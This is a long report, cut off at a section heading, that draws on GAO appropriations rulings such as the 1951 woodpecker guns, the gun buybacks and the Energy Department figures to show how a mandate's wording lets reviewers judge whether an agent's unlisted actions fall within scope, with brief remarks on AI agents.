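# Writing an Agent's Mandate So That Reviewers Can Tell What Falls Outside It

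## The problem of the unlisted action, and why federal spending law is evidence on it

A person or body that delegates a task (the principal) normally writes down what the one carrying it out (the agent) is to achieve and within what limits. That text is the mandate. Agents include government departments and employees, and now AI systems that carry out tasks for users. No mandate lists every step its task will need, so sooner or later an agent takes an action that the text does not mention, and a reviewer has to judge whether the action was part of the task. Wording a mandate so that a reviewer can make that judgement is an old problem, and the US government has an unusually long written record of dealing with it.

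In October 1951 the Department of the Interior put a case of this sort to the Comptroller General, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and rules on how agencies may use public money. Woodpeckers were causing expensive damage to the wooden structures that carried the electricity lines of one of the department's agencies, the Southwestern Power Administration. The agency wanted to shoot the birds and had asked the Army for guns and ammunition, but the Army had none of the right type and did not object to the agency's buying them elsewhere. Congress had granted Southwestern one sum for building transmission lines and another for running them, and neither grant mentioned firearms or birds. In GAO's *B-105977* (1951), the Comptroller General allowed the agency to buy the guns with the construction money and the ammunition with the operating money, provided that officials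 first determined that the purchase was necessary, or in the government's interest, for protecting the lines.

Reviewers would have faced the same question even with a longer list. To cover this purchase, the drafters of the 1951 act would have had to foresee the woodpeckers and predict that the Army would have nothing suitable to supply. If they had written only "firearms" into the act, the word would have covered guns for any use, and a reviewer would still have had to ask what these guns were for. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), a treatise that officials call the Red Book, says in its chapter on purpose that nobody expects an act to specify every item of expenditure, and that doing so would not be reasonably possible.

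Stating only the goal leaves the reviewer no better off. Also in 1951, GAO ruled twice on whether the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold hydroelectric power from the Columbia River, could spend money on rainmaking. More rain meant more water behind the dams and more power to sell, so both proposals plainly served the agency's goal. In July, in GAO's *Comments on Use of Bonneville Power Administration Appropriated Funds* (1951), the office accepted a contract for a survey of whether rainmaking was feasible, so long as the contractor counted as an organisation of experts and consultants and the survey took no more than a year. (The Red Book's later account omits these conditions and rests the ruling on Bonneville's statutory role in selling power.)

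In September, GAO refused to let Bonneville pay for the rainmaking itself out of an emergency fund. In *Comments on Bonneville Power Administration's Authority to Induce Precipitation Above Grand* (1951), it held that a seasonal dry spell was not an emergency and that a lower output of electricity was not an interruption of service. The other proposal was only for a study, but GAO based its refusal on the wording of the fund rather than on that difference. If the mandate had said only "supply the region with power", a reviewer would have had no such basis for refusing, and any scheme that produced electricity would have been allowed.

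### Scope, permission and agreement among reviewers

The scope of a mandate is the set of actions it authorises, by name or by implication. An incidental action is one the mandate does not name but carrying it out calls for, as protecting the power lines called for buying guns. Scope is different from technical permission, which is what the surrounding system will let an agent do. Southwestern had more than $3 million for construction, and a dealer could have filled its order for shotguns whether or not the order was in scope. Similarly, an AI agent's password may give it access to more than its task requires.

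In this report, a question of scope is "decidable" if competent reviewers who have the same text and the same record of the facts would answer it alike. In computer science, by contrast, a problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no on every input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some problems have no such algorithm. Spending law has no comparable procedure. The Comptroller General has never laid down a precise formula for what an appropriation covers, and GAO thinks one would almost certainly be unworkable because agencies differ so much. Reviewers may still agree on individual cases. How much they agree depends on who they are and what they have in front of them, so decidability in this sense is a matter of degree and a property of the text, the record and the reviewers together.

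Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. The introductory chapter of the Red Book, GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), quotes a Comptroller of the Treasury who, while overruling his office's earlier decisions in 1902, remarked that consistency is very easy, since it only takes insisting "that the horse is 16 feet high". If every reviewer misreads a mandate in the same way, questions about its scope are decidable, but the principal still does not get what it wanted.

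Whether an action was in scope is a separate question from whether it was wise. In 1960 GAO ruled that the Federal Aviation Administration could build its own access roads but could not help pay to improve county-owned roads, even though that would have been much cheaper. In the woodpecker case, the Comptroller General found that the grants could cover guns and left the agency to judge whether it needed them, so GAO did not have to decide whether shooting was the best remedy.

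Whether an action caused harm is a third question. Suppose an agency charges an expense to the wrong account for convenience, planning to correct it later with a transfer from the right one. Another appropriation would have covered the expense, and the public may end up no poorer, but the agency has still broken the purpose statute, which limits public money to the objects for which Congress granted it. Conversely, a contractor can do harm by botching a survey that was clearly in scope. Keeping the three questions separate probably helps reviewers agree, because a reviewer judging only scope needs the text and the record and does not have to put a value on the results.

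### Appropriations and the purpose statute

An appropriation is a law that authorises payments from the Treasury, and the US Constitution forbids any payment without one. Most appropriations also let an agency commit the government to future payments, such as by signing a contract. The legal framework chapter of GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) describes appropriations as legal authority rather than cash, which Congress limits by purpose, time and amount. These limits can be brief. The first general appropriation act, of 29 September 1789, granted $639,000 in a single sentence that divided it into four sums: $216,000 for the civil list, $137,000 for the department of war, $190,000 for unpaid warrants of the old board of treasury and $96,000 for pensions to invalids.

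Southwestern's construction money came with the same three limits. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 136* (1951) limits the purpose to building and acquiring transmission lines, substations and related facilities, and to the administrative expenses of that work. It limits the amount to $3,375,000, of which no more than $586,800 may go to personal services. It leaves the time open-ended, with the money "to remain available until expended". An expense must satisfy all three limits to be legal. The guns raised no problem of time or amount, so the dispute was entirely about purpose.

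Public money may be spent only when Congress has authorised it, and the absence of a prohibition is not enough, as the Supreme Court restated in 1976 in *United States v. MacCollom*. A reviewer who finds no mention of guns therefore cannot approve the purchase merely because nobody forbade it. The authority has to come from the words Congress enacted, and officials look for it there using the necessary-expense test, which is almost as old as the purpose statute.

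The purpose statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, now reads "Appropriations shall be applied only to the objects for which the appropriations were made", with an exception for whatever other laws provide. Congress first enacted the rule on 3 March 1809. Before 1982 the wording also included "and for no others". The revisers who restated the title that year cut the phrase as surplus, presumably because "only" already set the same limit.

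In the early years of the republic, few laws controlled how officials spent public money, and abuse was common. In 1809 Senator Hillhouse cited several cases and moved that the Senate look into ways of preventing more. The statute that followed did not stop the abuse. John C. Calhoun complained in 1816 and 1817 of the "great evil" of diverting money to other uses, and after the Civil War officials were still mixing funds together and adding leftover money from earlier grants to the current year's. One Treasury comptroller thought in 1883 that the statute had only written down what the Constitution already required. Another warned in 1898 that any disbursing officer who disregarded it did so "at his peril".

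Treasury officials reviewed federal spending at first, and they were issuing written decisions by 1817. In 1921 Congress gave the work to a new agency of its own, the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office. The head of an agency, or an official who has to certify or make a payment, can ask the Comptroller General for a decision before the money goes out, usually with a simple letter. Certifying officers have good reason to ask, because they are personally liable for improper payments. Decisions on the government's accounts bind the executive branch, although the Comptroller General cannot enforce them.

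### What the rulings can show about other agents

This record is useful because officials have been answering one question for two centuries, under a statute whose substance has hardly changed. The agencies and the wording of their grants differ, so readers can compare how officials treated the same kind of proposal under different texts, as with Bonneville's. Readers can also check the reasoning. In the woodpecker decision, which takes little more than a page, the Comptroller General quotes both grants, describes the damage, states the general rule and applies it. Later officials treat such decisions as precedents, and when they overrule one, they do so openly. Private employers seldom write down why an employee's unlisted action was or was not part of the job, so a comparable archive for them would be hard to find.

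The archive has systematic gaps. Very few decisions from before 1894 are in print, and the comptroller who began the annual volumes in that decade chose decisions general enough to serve as precedents. A question also normally reaches the comptrollers only when somebody doubts the answer, so the rulings are mostly about actions that are hard to place inside or outside scope. We can use them to study how reviewers reason about difficult actions, but not to estimate how often reviewers would agree about ordinary ones.

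They also do not measure agreement directly, since one office gives one answer. The closest substitute for a second reviewer is the same office at a later date, and it has not always agreed with its earlier answers. In 1998 GAO overruled its earlier decisions on buying business cards, and in 2004 it modified those on kitchen appliances for staff. GAO says such changes reflect its willingness to consider what society expects of a workplace. If that is right, reviewers in different decades can each be able to decide a question and still reach different answers, even though the wording of the grant has not changed.

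Applying these lessons to other agents takes some care, partly because the agents here are human officials. Before reading a statute, they already know roughly what a power company does and what would look absurd in an audit. Some of them could lose their own money if they guess wrong. They can also wait for an answer. The Interior Department wrote on 8 October and received its answer eight weeks later, on 3 December. A software agent might take many thousands of actions in that time, and personal liability does not deter it.

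Spending is also easy to review because it comes in definite amounts and leaves records. An accountant can often correct a mistake by moving the charge to the right account. Deleting a file or disclosing a secret may cost nothing, and no accounting entry can reverse it. Congress can also limit the amount spent, which provides a further check when the wording of a purpose turns out too loose. There is no obvious equivalent to that limit for actions in general.

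Finally, Congress is an unusual principal because hundreds of members with different aims vote on one text, and they may need vague wording to pass it. An employer who is vague has more often failed to think ahead. An employer can also clear up a doubt in a short conversation, while Congress has to legislate. If its members informally approve a transfer of funds that no statute authorises, their approval has no legal force.

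Politics can also affect the reviewer. In November 2026 President Trump picked Eric Ueland, a deputy at the White House's own budget office, to lead GAO for a 15-year term, after GAO had challenged the administration's spending (Heckman, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*, 2026). Later that month the choice faced difficulties in the outgoing Congress (Heckman, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). If GAO's rulings changed with its head, the wording of a grant would not be the cause, and better drafting could do only a limited amount to prevent the change.

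## How the grant is worded, from a single named payment to "necessary expenses"

Congress can describe the purpose of a grant very narrowly. On 23 March 1896 it authorised and directed the Secretary of the Treasury "to pay to George H. Lott, a citizen of Mississippi," the sum of $148. GAO's Red Book uses this act as an example of wording that leaves officials no discretion. A reviewer can answer almost any question about its scope from that one sentence. If another agency had already paid Lott from its own funds and wanted the $148 as reimbursement, it would get nothing, because GAO ruled in 1964 that wording of this type allows payment only to the named person. The reviewer would still need some facts, such as whether the claimant was the George Lott named in the act, but would not need another statute.

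Few purposes are as simple as making a single named payment. A reviewer can tell from an appropriation for a single object, such as a monument at George Washington's birthplace, what officials are to build and where, but not everything that building it involves. In 1896 the Comptroller of the Treasury decided that the monument money also covered an iron fence, as incidental to the monument, because officials thought the fence necessary for protection.

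Other appropriations each fund a single programme. For 2016, Congress gave the Interior Department $452 million "for payments in lieu of taxes under chapter 69 of title 31". These payments compensate local governments for federal land they cannot tax. The grant sets the amount and limits the money to the payments and the cost of administering them. It does not define the programme, so a reviewer has to read chapter 69 to find out which governments qualify and for how much.

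The broadest grants are lump sums for an agency's work as a whole. The Consumer Product Safety Commission receives a single appropriation "for necessary expenses of the Consumer Product Safety Commission". These words identify little beyond whose expenses the money covers. In 1925 and 1959, GAO interpreted "necessary expenses" as miscellaneous running costs that arise from and relate directly to the agency's work. A reviewer then has to find out what that work is, usually from the statute that created the agency. The Denali Commission, for example, had an annual grant for its "expenses", a word that doesn't settle whether the money could pay for fuel storage tanks in rural Alaska. GAO decided in 2014 that it could, because of the mission Congress had given the commission in separate legislation.

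Some statutes that affect whether a grant covers an expense apply to every agency. Until 1982, an agency broke the purpose statute if it provided telephone service to its employees' credit union, even if the credit union reimbursed it. Congress then authorised agencies to provide such services, and they could pay for them from ordinary operating grants, even though the wording of those grants had not changed. A reviewer who read only the grant could not have known that the answer had changed. Two reviewers can also disagree about a lump sum without either misreading it, if one has missed a statute that the other found.

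### The common meaning of the words

GAO gives the words in an appropriation, and in the programme legislation behind it, their common meaning unless there is a clear indication that Congress intended something else. In 1961 it held that a grant for the "replacement" of state roads damaged by the construction of a nearby federal dam could be used to restore the roads to their former condition, but not to widen them. In 1962 it held that money for extending and remodelling the State Department's building did not cover a pneumatic tube for sending documents to the White House.

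Treasury comptrollers had read grants in the same way. In 1899 they refused to let an appropriation for topographical surveys "in the United States" pay for surveys in Puerto Rico, which the country had taken from Spain the year before. In 1905 they refused to let an appropriation for an electrical generating plant in the Baltimore customhouse pay for putting the plant in a nearby post office, even though it would have served both buildings and reduced running costs.

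Reviewers can apply words like these fairly mechanically, because they can check which building a plant is in or how wide a road used to be. "Modification" was harder to apply. The Reclamation Safety of Dams Act let the Interior Department modify existing dams to keep them safe, and the department wanted to put some of the Act's money towards a new one, Cliff Dam in Arizona. The new dam would replace Horseshoe Dam, which the department planned to breach, and deal with safety problems at Bartlett Dam downstream, which the department would leave as it was. One of the department's senior lawyers argued that the dams formed an integrated system, so a new dam was a modification of the system and therefore of the two old dams.

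In GAO's *Application of Reclamation Safety of Dams Funds* (1986), the Acting Comptroller General rejected this argument, mainly because of the act's other provisions. One section referred to "structural modification" and divided the costs according to why the existing dam needed changing. Another required the department to report to Congress on an existing dam before modifying it, and Congress would surely have required a similar report on a new dam if it had meant to pay for one. The act's history also counted against the argument. When the department first asked for the legislation in 1978, it treated modifying a dam and replacing it as alternatives. In 1982 and 1983 it supported amending the act to allow new dams, which would hardly have been necessary if the act already allowed them.

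The department's argument depended on treating the thing to be modified as a system of dams rather than a single dam. If a reviewer accepts that, nearly any construction on the same river counts as a modification of the system. But government lawyers did disagree about what the word meant, even if one side had an interest in building a dam, and GAO needed the other sections and the history to explain its answer. A word's common meaning may therefore convince one reviewer but not another.

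### Why savings do not cure a mismatch

Putting the Baltimore plant in the post office would have saved money, and so would helping to improve the county roads that the Federal Aviation Administration needed in 1960, but officials refused both. GAO explained the principle more fully in a case where it agreed that its own answer cost more.

The case concerned the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against their agencies' personnel decisions. The board preferred to send a hearing officer to the employee's home area, but when it ran short of money in 1979, it required everyone to come to its field offices instead. Agencies, employees and unions offered to pay the officers' travel costs, and in 1980 GAO ruled that the board could not accept. Congress cut the board's funding by 16 per cent in December 1981, and the board stopped the travel again. An agency then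 had to send several staff and witnesses to a hearing, which cost the government far more than sending one officer. The board, the Department of Agriculture, the Internal Revenue Service and a member of Congress asked GAO to reconsider.

In GAO's *Reconsideration of MSPB's authority to accept reimbursement for hearing officers travel expenses* (1982), the Comptroller General was sympathetic but refused to let the Merit Systems Protection Board accept travel money from other agencies. The board had a legal duty to provide the hearings, and Congress had given it money to do so. No other agency had an appropriation for the board's hearing officers, and their travel was not a necessary expense of any other agency's work. The Economy Act lets agencies buy services from one another, but GAO held that it does not cover services the providing agency must already perform with its own appropriation.

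GAO's broader reason was that when Congress sets an amount, it also sets the size of the programme. If the board could supplement its grant with other agencies' money, it could run a larger programme than Congress had approved. GAO left the remedy to Congress, which could authorise reimbursement or give the board more money. GAO preferred the second option, partly because not all agencies could afford to pay for hearings.

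The rule probably also makes scope easier to review. If savings could bring an expense within a grant, reviewers would first have to estimate the cost of each alternative, and those with different estimates would reach different answers. Under the rule, they only need to compare the proposal with the grant's wording. The drawback is that the government sometimes knowingly takes the more expensive route, as it did with the hearings.

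### Committee reports and other guidance outside the act

Members of Congress often have views on how an agency should divide a lump sum, and they usually state them outside the act. Appropriations committees publish reports with their bills, and the members who negotiate the final version between the House and Senate add a joint explanatory statement. *Appropriations Bills*, a guide to this "report language", describes it as more detailed guidance than the bill provides.

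GAO's leading decision on whether such guidance binds an agency came in October 1975. In their report on a defence appropriation, the negotiators had told the Navy to adapt whichever new fighter the Air Force selected. The Air Force selected the F-16, but the Navy chose the F-18. LTV Aerospace, which had lost the contract, protested to GAO that the Navy had ignored Congress. GAO rejected the argument because the instruction was only in the report, and the act gave the Navy a lump sum with no such condition. When Congress grants a lump sum without restricting it by statute, GAO infers that Congress does not mean to impose legal restrictions, even if the reports contain instructions for spending it.

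GAO later applied this rule to the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had received recommendations from two committees on where to place new staff. The recommendations did not bind the service because neither committee had put them in the legislation. If committee reports did bind agencies, an agency in this position might have to follow conflicting instructions.

To limit what the executive branch can do with an appropriation, Congress has to put the limit in the statute. In an opinion on the B-1 bomber, GAO compared the bomber with a planned breeder reactor. The statute authorising the reactor said the money was for building and operating a demonstration plant, and that description limited what the executive branch could do. The defence acts for fiscal year 1977 contained no similar limit on producing the bomber, and GAO held that committee reports could not supply one.

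Reports can still help a reviewer interpret words that Congress enacted. In the LTV decision, GAO distinguished between using legislative history to explain a statute's language and using it to add something the statute does not contain. The Cliff Dam opinion is an example of the first use, because "modification" was in the act and the history helped show what it meant. The Navy's act contained no wording about adapting an Air Force fighter, so the report had no such language to explain.

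The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same rule in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). From 1978 to 1985 the Indian Health Service spent part of its yearly lump sum on clinical services for disabled Indian children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the programme but never mentioned it in a statute. When the service ended the programme to set up a nationwide one, children eligible for it sued. A district court ruled for them, and an appeals court agreed. The appeals court held that courts could review the decision, partly because the legislative history of the appropriation acts repeatedly referred to the programme.

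The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the history created no legal duty, and that courts may not review how an agency allocates a lump sum as long as the money serves purposes the statutes permit. Treating disabled Indian children across the country was clearly one of those purposes. The Court left open the children's separate claim that the service had violated their constitutional right to due process.

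Lawrence (2024), in *Second-Class Administrative Law*, criticises the second part of that holding. Someone harmed by a federal agency's arbitrary decision can normally challenge it in court unless Congress has ruled this out. For lump-sum allocations, courts now presume the opposite, and Lawrence considers the category ill-defined. The Court justified the exception by a tradition of refusing to review such decisions, but Lawrence found no such tradition before the case. The government's lawyer first raised it explicitly in rebuttal at oral argument. This criticism does not depend on treating committee reports as law, since a court could still ask whether the service had a sensible reason for closing the children's programme.

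Agencies have political reasons to follow reports. The Senate Defense Subcommittee took up the LTV decision in its hearings on the fighter programmes, and an agency that disregards such a committee will need its support for next year's money. This gives the committee bargaining power, but it does not help a reviewer decide whether last year's spending was in scope.

### The Energy Department's figures for 2025

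Congress can make a report binding by referring to it in the act, which is called incorporation by reference. GAO applied this principle to the Department of Energy on 4 June 2026. Representative Kaptur and Senator Murray had asked in July 2025 whether the department was spending its money lawfully, because the 2025 figures in its budget documents did not match what Congress had enacted.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) begins with the department's appropriation act for fiscal year 2024. Section 301(d) of the act requires the department to spend its money "for the programs, projects, and activities specified" in the "Final Bill" column of a table in an explanatory statement. Section 4 identifies the statement as the one printed in the Senate section of the Congressional Record on or about 5 March 2024. For 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution instead of a new act of this kind.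 The resolution gave agencies money "at the level" of 2024 and under the same authority and conditions.

In its 2026 budget request, the department listed the amounts it considered "enacted" for 2025. Some of these differed from the amounts in the "Final Bill" column in each of six accounts: renewable energy and efficiency, nuclear energy, fossil energy, the clean-up of uranium enrichment plants, other non-defence clean-up, and science. For geothermal technologies, the department listed $487,909,000, more than four times the $118,000,000 in the column.

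GAO first had to decide whether the column was law. An explanatory statement normally is not, but outside material becomes binding if the statute clearly expresses an intention to incorporate it and readers can identify it from the statute's words. In 2008, GAO had applied this test to seven provisions that referred to passages in another explanatory statement, and had found the allocations in those passages binding. Section 301(d) also met the test, because it names the table and the column, and section 4 gives their location.

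GAO held that the 2024 figures still applied in 2025, because the continuing resolution had carried forward the conditions of the 2024 act. Congress had exempted only three of the department's accounts from the explanatory statement, those for nuclear weapons, nuclear non-proliferation and the clean-up of defence sites.

The figures therefore worked much like separate appropriations, each with its own ceiling. Spending above a ceiling could break the purpose statute, even if the money went to something else the wider account covered. GAO had found such a violation in 2017, because the Forest Service had used money set aside for buying aircraft on other purposes of the same lump sum. Exceeding a ceiling could also break the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated.

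GAO did not conclude that the department had broken either law. An agency violates them by spending money or committing to spend it, not by putting a figure in a budget request. GAO had data from other work in which some of the department's commitments appeared to exceed the ceilings in five of the six accounts. But the department might have lawfully covered the excess with money left over from earlier years or with transfers that Congress had authorised. GAO had asked the department for facts and legal views in November 2025 and the White House budget office in February 2026, and neither had replied. GAO therefore concluded only that, to the extent that the department had exceeded the limits with 2025 money, it should report a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

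The headline of Marshall (2026), *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, went further than GAO's decision, although the article noted that it was unclear whether the department had spent the money as listed. Any two reviewers with the table would agree that the ceiling for geothermal technologies was $118 million, so the wording of the mandate was not GAO's difficulty. But they could not agree on whether the department had exceeded that ceiling without knowing which money it had used.

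### What specific wording costs

Specific wording reduces what a reviewer has to look up and leaves less room for an argument like the one about Cliff Dam. It also commits the principal to a plan that may go out of date. Congress settled amounts in March 2024 that still governed money it granted a year later, and it had to write an exception to free the three defence accounts from the old table. The Indian Health Service had a lump sum, so it could replace a regional programme with a national one without waiting for new legislation. That flexibility hurt the children who lost their services, since no statute mentioned the programme they wanted to keep.

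A drafter can be specific about some things and open about others. The "Final Bill" column fixes how much the department may spend on geothermal technologies, but it does not list the contracts the department should sign. The Baltimore appropriation was specific about the building, which turned out to be the detail that mattered.

The Red Book's summary does not show whether Congress cared which building housed the plant. Congress may have had a reason for choosing the customhouse, or the drafter may simply have copied the plan as it stood that year. A reviewer who applies the common meaning of the words enforces the limit either way. A principal who adds details only to describe how it currently pictures the task will therefore create limits it never intended, and the agent will have to ask permission for something the principal would have been happy with.

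## Deciding whether an unlisted action serves the purpose

Sometimes the wording of a grant neither covers nor excludes an expense, as with the fence around the monument at Washington's birthplace. The reviewer then has to decide whether the expense is close enough to the purpose Congress stated. The Comptroller General set out a rule for this in 1927, and GAO still quotes it. When Congress appropriates money for a particular object, it also implicitly authorises expenses that are "necessary or proper or incident to the proper execution of the object". Under the 1927 decision, an agency could not rely on this implied authority if a law prohibited the expense, another appropriation provided for it more specifically, or earlier appropriation acts showed that Congress allowed such expenses only when it said so expressly.

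Later officials shortened the rule. In the woodpecker decision of 1951, the Comptroller General mentioned only prohibitions and more specific appropriations as exceptions. In 1981 GAO quoted the 1927 exceptions again and added that an expense must bear a "logical relationship" to the appropriation, meaning that it must contribute directly to what the appropriation is for. GAO's *Presidio Trust* (2006) quotes only the opening of the 1927 rule and follows it with the test in its modern form, for which it cites a decision from 1984:

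1. The expense must have a logical relationship to the appropriation that the agency wants to charge.
2. No law may prohibit the expense.
3. No other appropriation may provide for it.

A reviewer has to search other statutes to find a prohibition or a competing appropriation. Assessing the logical relationship takes more judgement, and GAO devotes more than 200 pages of the Red Book to it.

### How necessary is "necessary"?

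An agency does not have to show that its task would fail without the expense. The monument, for example, could have stood without a fence. Nor does the agency have to show that it chose the only method, or the one GAO would have chosen. But GAO also holds that it isn't enough for an expense to be desirable, or even important. An expense does not qualify just because an official thinks it is a good idea, because it would have some general value to the government or society, or because private businesses pay for the same thing.

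An expense can be important without being necessary. The test is whether it helps with the particular thing Congress paid for, and an expense can do a lot of good without helping with that.

The leading statement of this idea is GAO's *Refreshments at Awards Ceremony* (1986). Agencies cannot normally feed their staff, because food is a personal expense, but the Social Security Administration wanted to serve a buffet at its annual awards ceremony. The Comptroller General allowed it, provided the agency determined that the refreshments would materially enhance the effectiveness of the ceremony. The decision depended on a statute on employee awards. GAO later explained that the statute authorised expenses necessary to honour the winners, and that GAO had interpreted those expenses to include refreshments.

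The Comptroller General concluded from the many earlier decisions on necessary expenses that a reviewer can judge an expense only in relation to the appropriation an agency wants to charge, not "in a vacuum". If a lump sum pays for several programmes, the reviewer has to consider the one that the expense is meant to serve. An expense that is proper under one grant may therefore be improper under another. Agencies generally may not buy insurance, for example, but in 1982 GAO let the Federal Bureau of Investigation insure an undercover business, mainly because insurance made the business more credible.

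Bonneville's two rainmaking proposals also had different outcomes under different grants of authority. Both would have helped Bonneville sell power, but GAO refused the one that Bonneville wanted to charge to its emergency fund.

### Whose purpose the expense serves

In the simplest cases, like the fence and the woodpecker guns, the spending protects or finishes the thing Congress paid for. In 1936 the Interior Department used money for maintaining "range improvements" to control coyotes and rodents. In 2001 GAO let the Federal Aviation Administration demolish an old control tower with money for building a new one, because the old tower would have blocked the view.

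Agencies can rely on this implied authority to fill a gap in a grant, but not to change its terms. For fiscal year 2001, Congress set aside up to $3 million to buy bison for a food programme on Indian reservations. It told the Department of Agriculture to buy from "Native American producers and Cooperative Organizations without competition". The department worried that Native American suppliers could not slaughter and process enough meat, so it argued that it could also buy from other cooperatives. Under its plan, the other cooperatives would have supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the ground bison and all the stew meat.

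GAO's *Intertribal Bison Cooperative* (2001) rejected the plan as contrary to the plain meaning of the act. The department did not need the plan anyway. Congress was buying the bison for people to eat, so slaughter and processing were necessary expenses of the purchase, even though the act did not mention them. Congress had not said who should do that work, so the department could hire any suitable firm, but it still had to buy the bison from the suppliers Congress had named.

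An expense can also fail because it serves a different agency's purpose. In 1984 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, settled an age discrimination case against two railway companies for $3.5 million. The commission distributed the money to 220 former employees after withholding income tax. The Internal Revenue Service later ruled that the commission counted as the employer and was also responsible for railway retirement taxes.

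In GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1986), the Comptroller General held that the commission did not have to withhold the employees' share of the taxes, because the court's judgment had not provided for it. The decision added that even if the commission did owe the taxes, it could not pay them from its appropriation, because Congress had funded it to enforce laws against discrimination and paying the taxes would have furthered a purpose of the IRS.

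### Two gun buybacks

In 1999 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started a $15 million programme in which local police paid people to hand in guns. The money came from grants for fighting drug-related crime in public housing, and Congress had listed eight activities that these grants could fund. HUD argued that buybacks fell under two of them: programmes "designed to reduce use of drugs", and payments to local police for extra security and protective services. It also pointed out that in 1998 Congress had added violent crime to the act's findings and to HUD's general power to make grants.

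GAO's *HUD Gun Buyback Initiative* (2000) rejected these arguments. Findings explain why Congress acted but do not authorise spending. The general power allowed HUD to make grants only in accordance with the rest of the act, so buybacks still had to fit one of the listed activities. HUD's studies linked guns to violence and drug dealing, but none showed that removing guns reduced drug use. Paying gun owners also didn't count as a security service, which GAO took to mean things like patrols and guards. In 1998 Congress had added violent crime to some of the listed activities, but not to either of the two HUD relied on.

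Less than three months later, GAO allowed a gun buyback funded by HUD's own inspector general, whose office investigates crime and fraud in the department's programmes. The inspector general had given $30,000 to the police in Washington, D.C., who paid $100 for each gun. The money came from the same appropriation as HUD's grants, but Congress had set this part aside for "efforts to combat violent crime in public and assisted housing" without listing eligible activities.

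The inspector general argued that the police were buying evidence, an expense GAO had long accepted as necessary for law enforcement. GAO's *Operation Safe Home* (2000) rejected one version of this argument. The guns could not be evidence of illegal possession, because the police had promised not to prosecute anyone for that, but they could be evidence of other crimes. The police had asked the people handing in guns for tips, and federal agents had tested the guns and tried to match them to crimes and suspects. According to the inspector general, the tips led to the seizure of more guns and closed several cases.

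HUD's rules also required police to trace and test the guns before destroying them. The two programmes were therefore much alike in practice, and the difference lay in how Congress had worded their authority. GAO explained in a footnote to the second opinion that HUD could fund only the activities on its list, while the inspector general had general authority. HUD might well have won if Congress had given it the inspector general's wording.

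### An exhibition in Moscow

The wording of the grant and a description of the activity are not always enough to decide whether the activity serves the purpose. In May 1987 HUD organised the American part of a ten-day construction exhibition in Moscow. An agency doesn't need specific permission to take part in an exhibition. In 1936, for example, GAO let the Federal Power Commission show exhibits at a conference because the commission had authority to collect and distribute information about the electricity industry. HUD had comparable powers to exchange information on housing with other countries and to carry out research.

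GAO's *Comments on HUD Commercial Trade Promotion Activities* (1988) nevertheless held that HUD's spending was illegal, because its primary purpose was to help American companies sell their products. HUD's publicity described an effort to generate Soviet commercial interest, and its officials had led an advance marketing trip to Moscow. Some of the companies it recruited sold airport runway sweepers or drapery hardware. HUD had also divided its expenses under the housing agreement with the Soviet Union into "technical" and "commercial". HUD could have used its appropriations if the benefit to trade had been a by-product of authorised research on American housing.

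A reviewer could not have decided this case from the invoices for the exhibition hall alone, because GAO needed HUD's account of why it went to the exhibition. GAO (1989) also held that HUD could not use its official entertainment money for smaller expenses connected with the exhibition, since the exhibition itself was unauthorised.

### New duties and ending a programme

Congress sometimes gives an agency a new duty without new money. The agency can then use an existing appropriation if the duty is sufficiently related to the purposes of that appropriation. In 1935 GAO let the Securities and Exchange Commission use its operating money for duties that Congress added after appropriating it. In 2014 GAO applied the same rule to a statute that required the Department of Health and Human Services to make payments to health plans but did not appropriate money for them.

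An agency can also pay for preparatory work in this way. The National Science Foundation used its existing 1967 appropriation to plan and set up offices for a new sea-grant programme with similar purposes. Congress can rule this out, as it did for an Energy Department loan programme that GAO considered in 2007. If Congress later provides money specifically for the new duty, the agency may not use it to repay the old appropriation unless a statute allows that.

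If Congress has made a programme mandatory, the agency running it cannot use the programme's money to shut it down. In 1973 the administration tried to end several programmes of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, arguing in part that it had requested no money for the office for the following year. A federal district court held that money appropriated to carry out the programmes could not pay for ending them.

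An agency may end a programme that is not mandatory as long as what remains is still consistent with the legislation. So the reviewer must consider the wider purpose as well as the part that is closing. In 1977 GAO let the Air Force stop producing the B-1 bomber, which no statute required it to build. In 1982 the Energy Department could use money for fossil energy research and development to close some fossil energy programmes. But GAO had ruled in 1965 and 1971 that the Surgeon General could not close every Public Health Service hospital, because a major part of the Public Health Service Act would not have worked without them.

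### The Architect of the Capitol's contracts

GAO's *Architect of the Capitol* (2026) applies the test to two ordinary office contracts. In fiscal year 2023 the Architect of the Capitol, the agency that looks after the Capitol's buildings and grounds, changed an existing contract to provide human resources support to its chief engineer's office. Two later changes, which used no extra money, added reports on which employees were eligible for more remote work and a survey of remote-work policies across the legislative branch. The other contract was for advice on the agency's business processes and organisation. The agency charged both contracts to a $145 million account for construction and operations, and its inspector general asked GAO whether this was allowed.

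GAO began with the text of the appropriation. Apart from salaries, the money was for "all necessary expenses for surveys and studies, construction, operation, and general and administrative support" connected with the agency's facilities and activities. Congress had neither mentioned nor excluded these contracts, so GAO had to decide whether each one was reasonably related to an authorised function, while leaving the agency some discretion.

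The human resources contract matched two phrases in the grant, "general and administrative support" and "surveys and studies". GAO then looked at the agency's other legislation, under which the agency should develop human resources programmes. It also noted that organisations that manage a workforce commonly have such expenses. GAO therefore found that the agency could reasonably see a logical relationship between the contract and the grant.

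GAO relied on the same phrases for the business advice. It reasoned that a contract to improve how the agency organised and managed its workforce "could be considered" a human resource and operational expense. This connection is looser, but GAO only had to decide whether the agency's view was reasonable. GAO knew of no law prohibiting either contract and found no appropriation that covered them more specifically.

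The inspector general had also pointed out that another division normally did the human resources work. GAO treated this only as a question of whether the agency had moved money in a way the law restricted, not as a question of purpose. It found that the agency had not.

### Is "logical relationship" too elastic?

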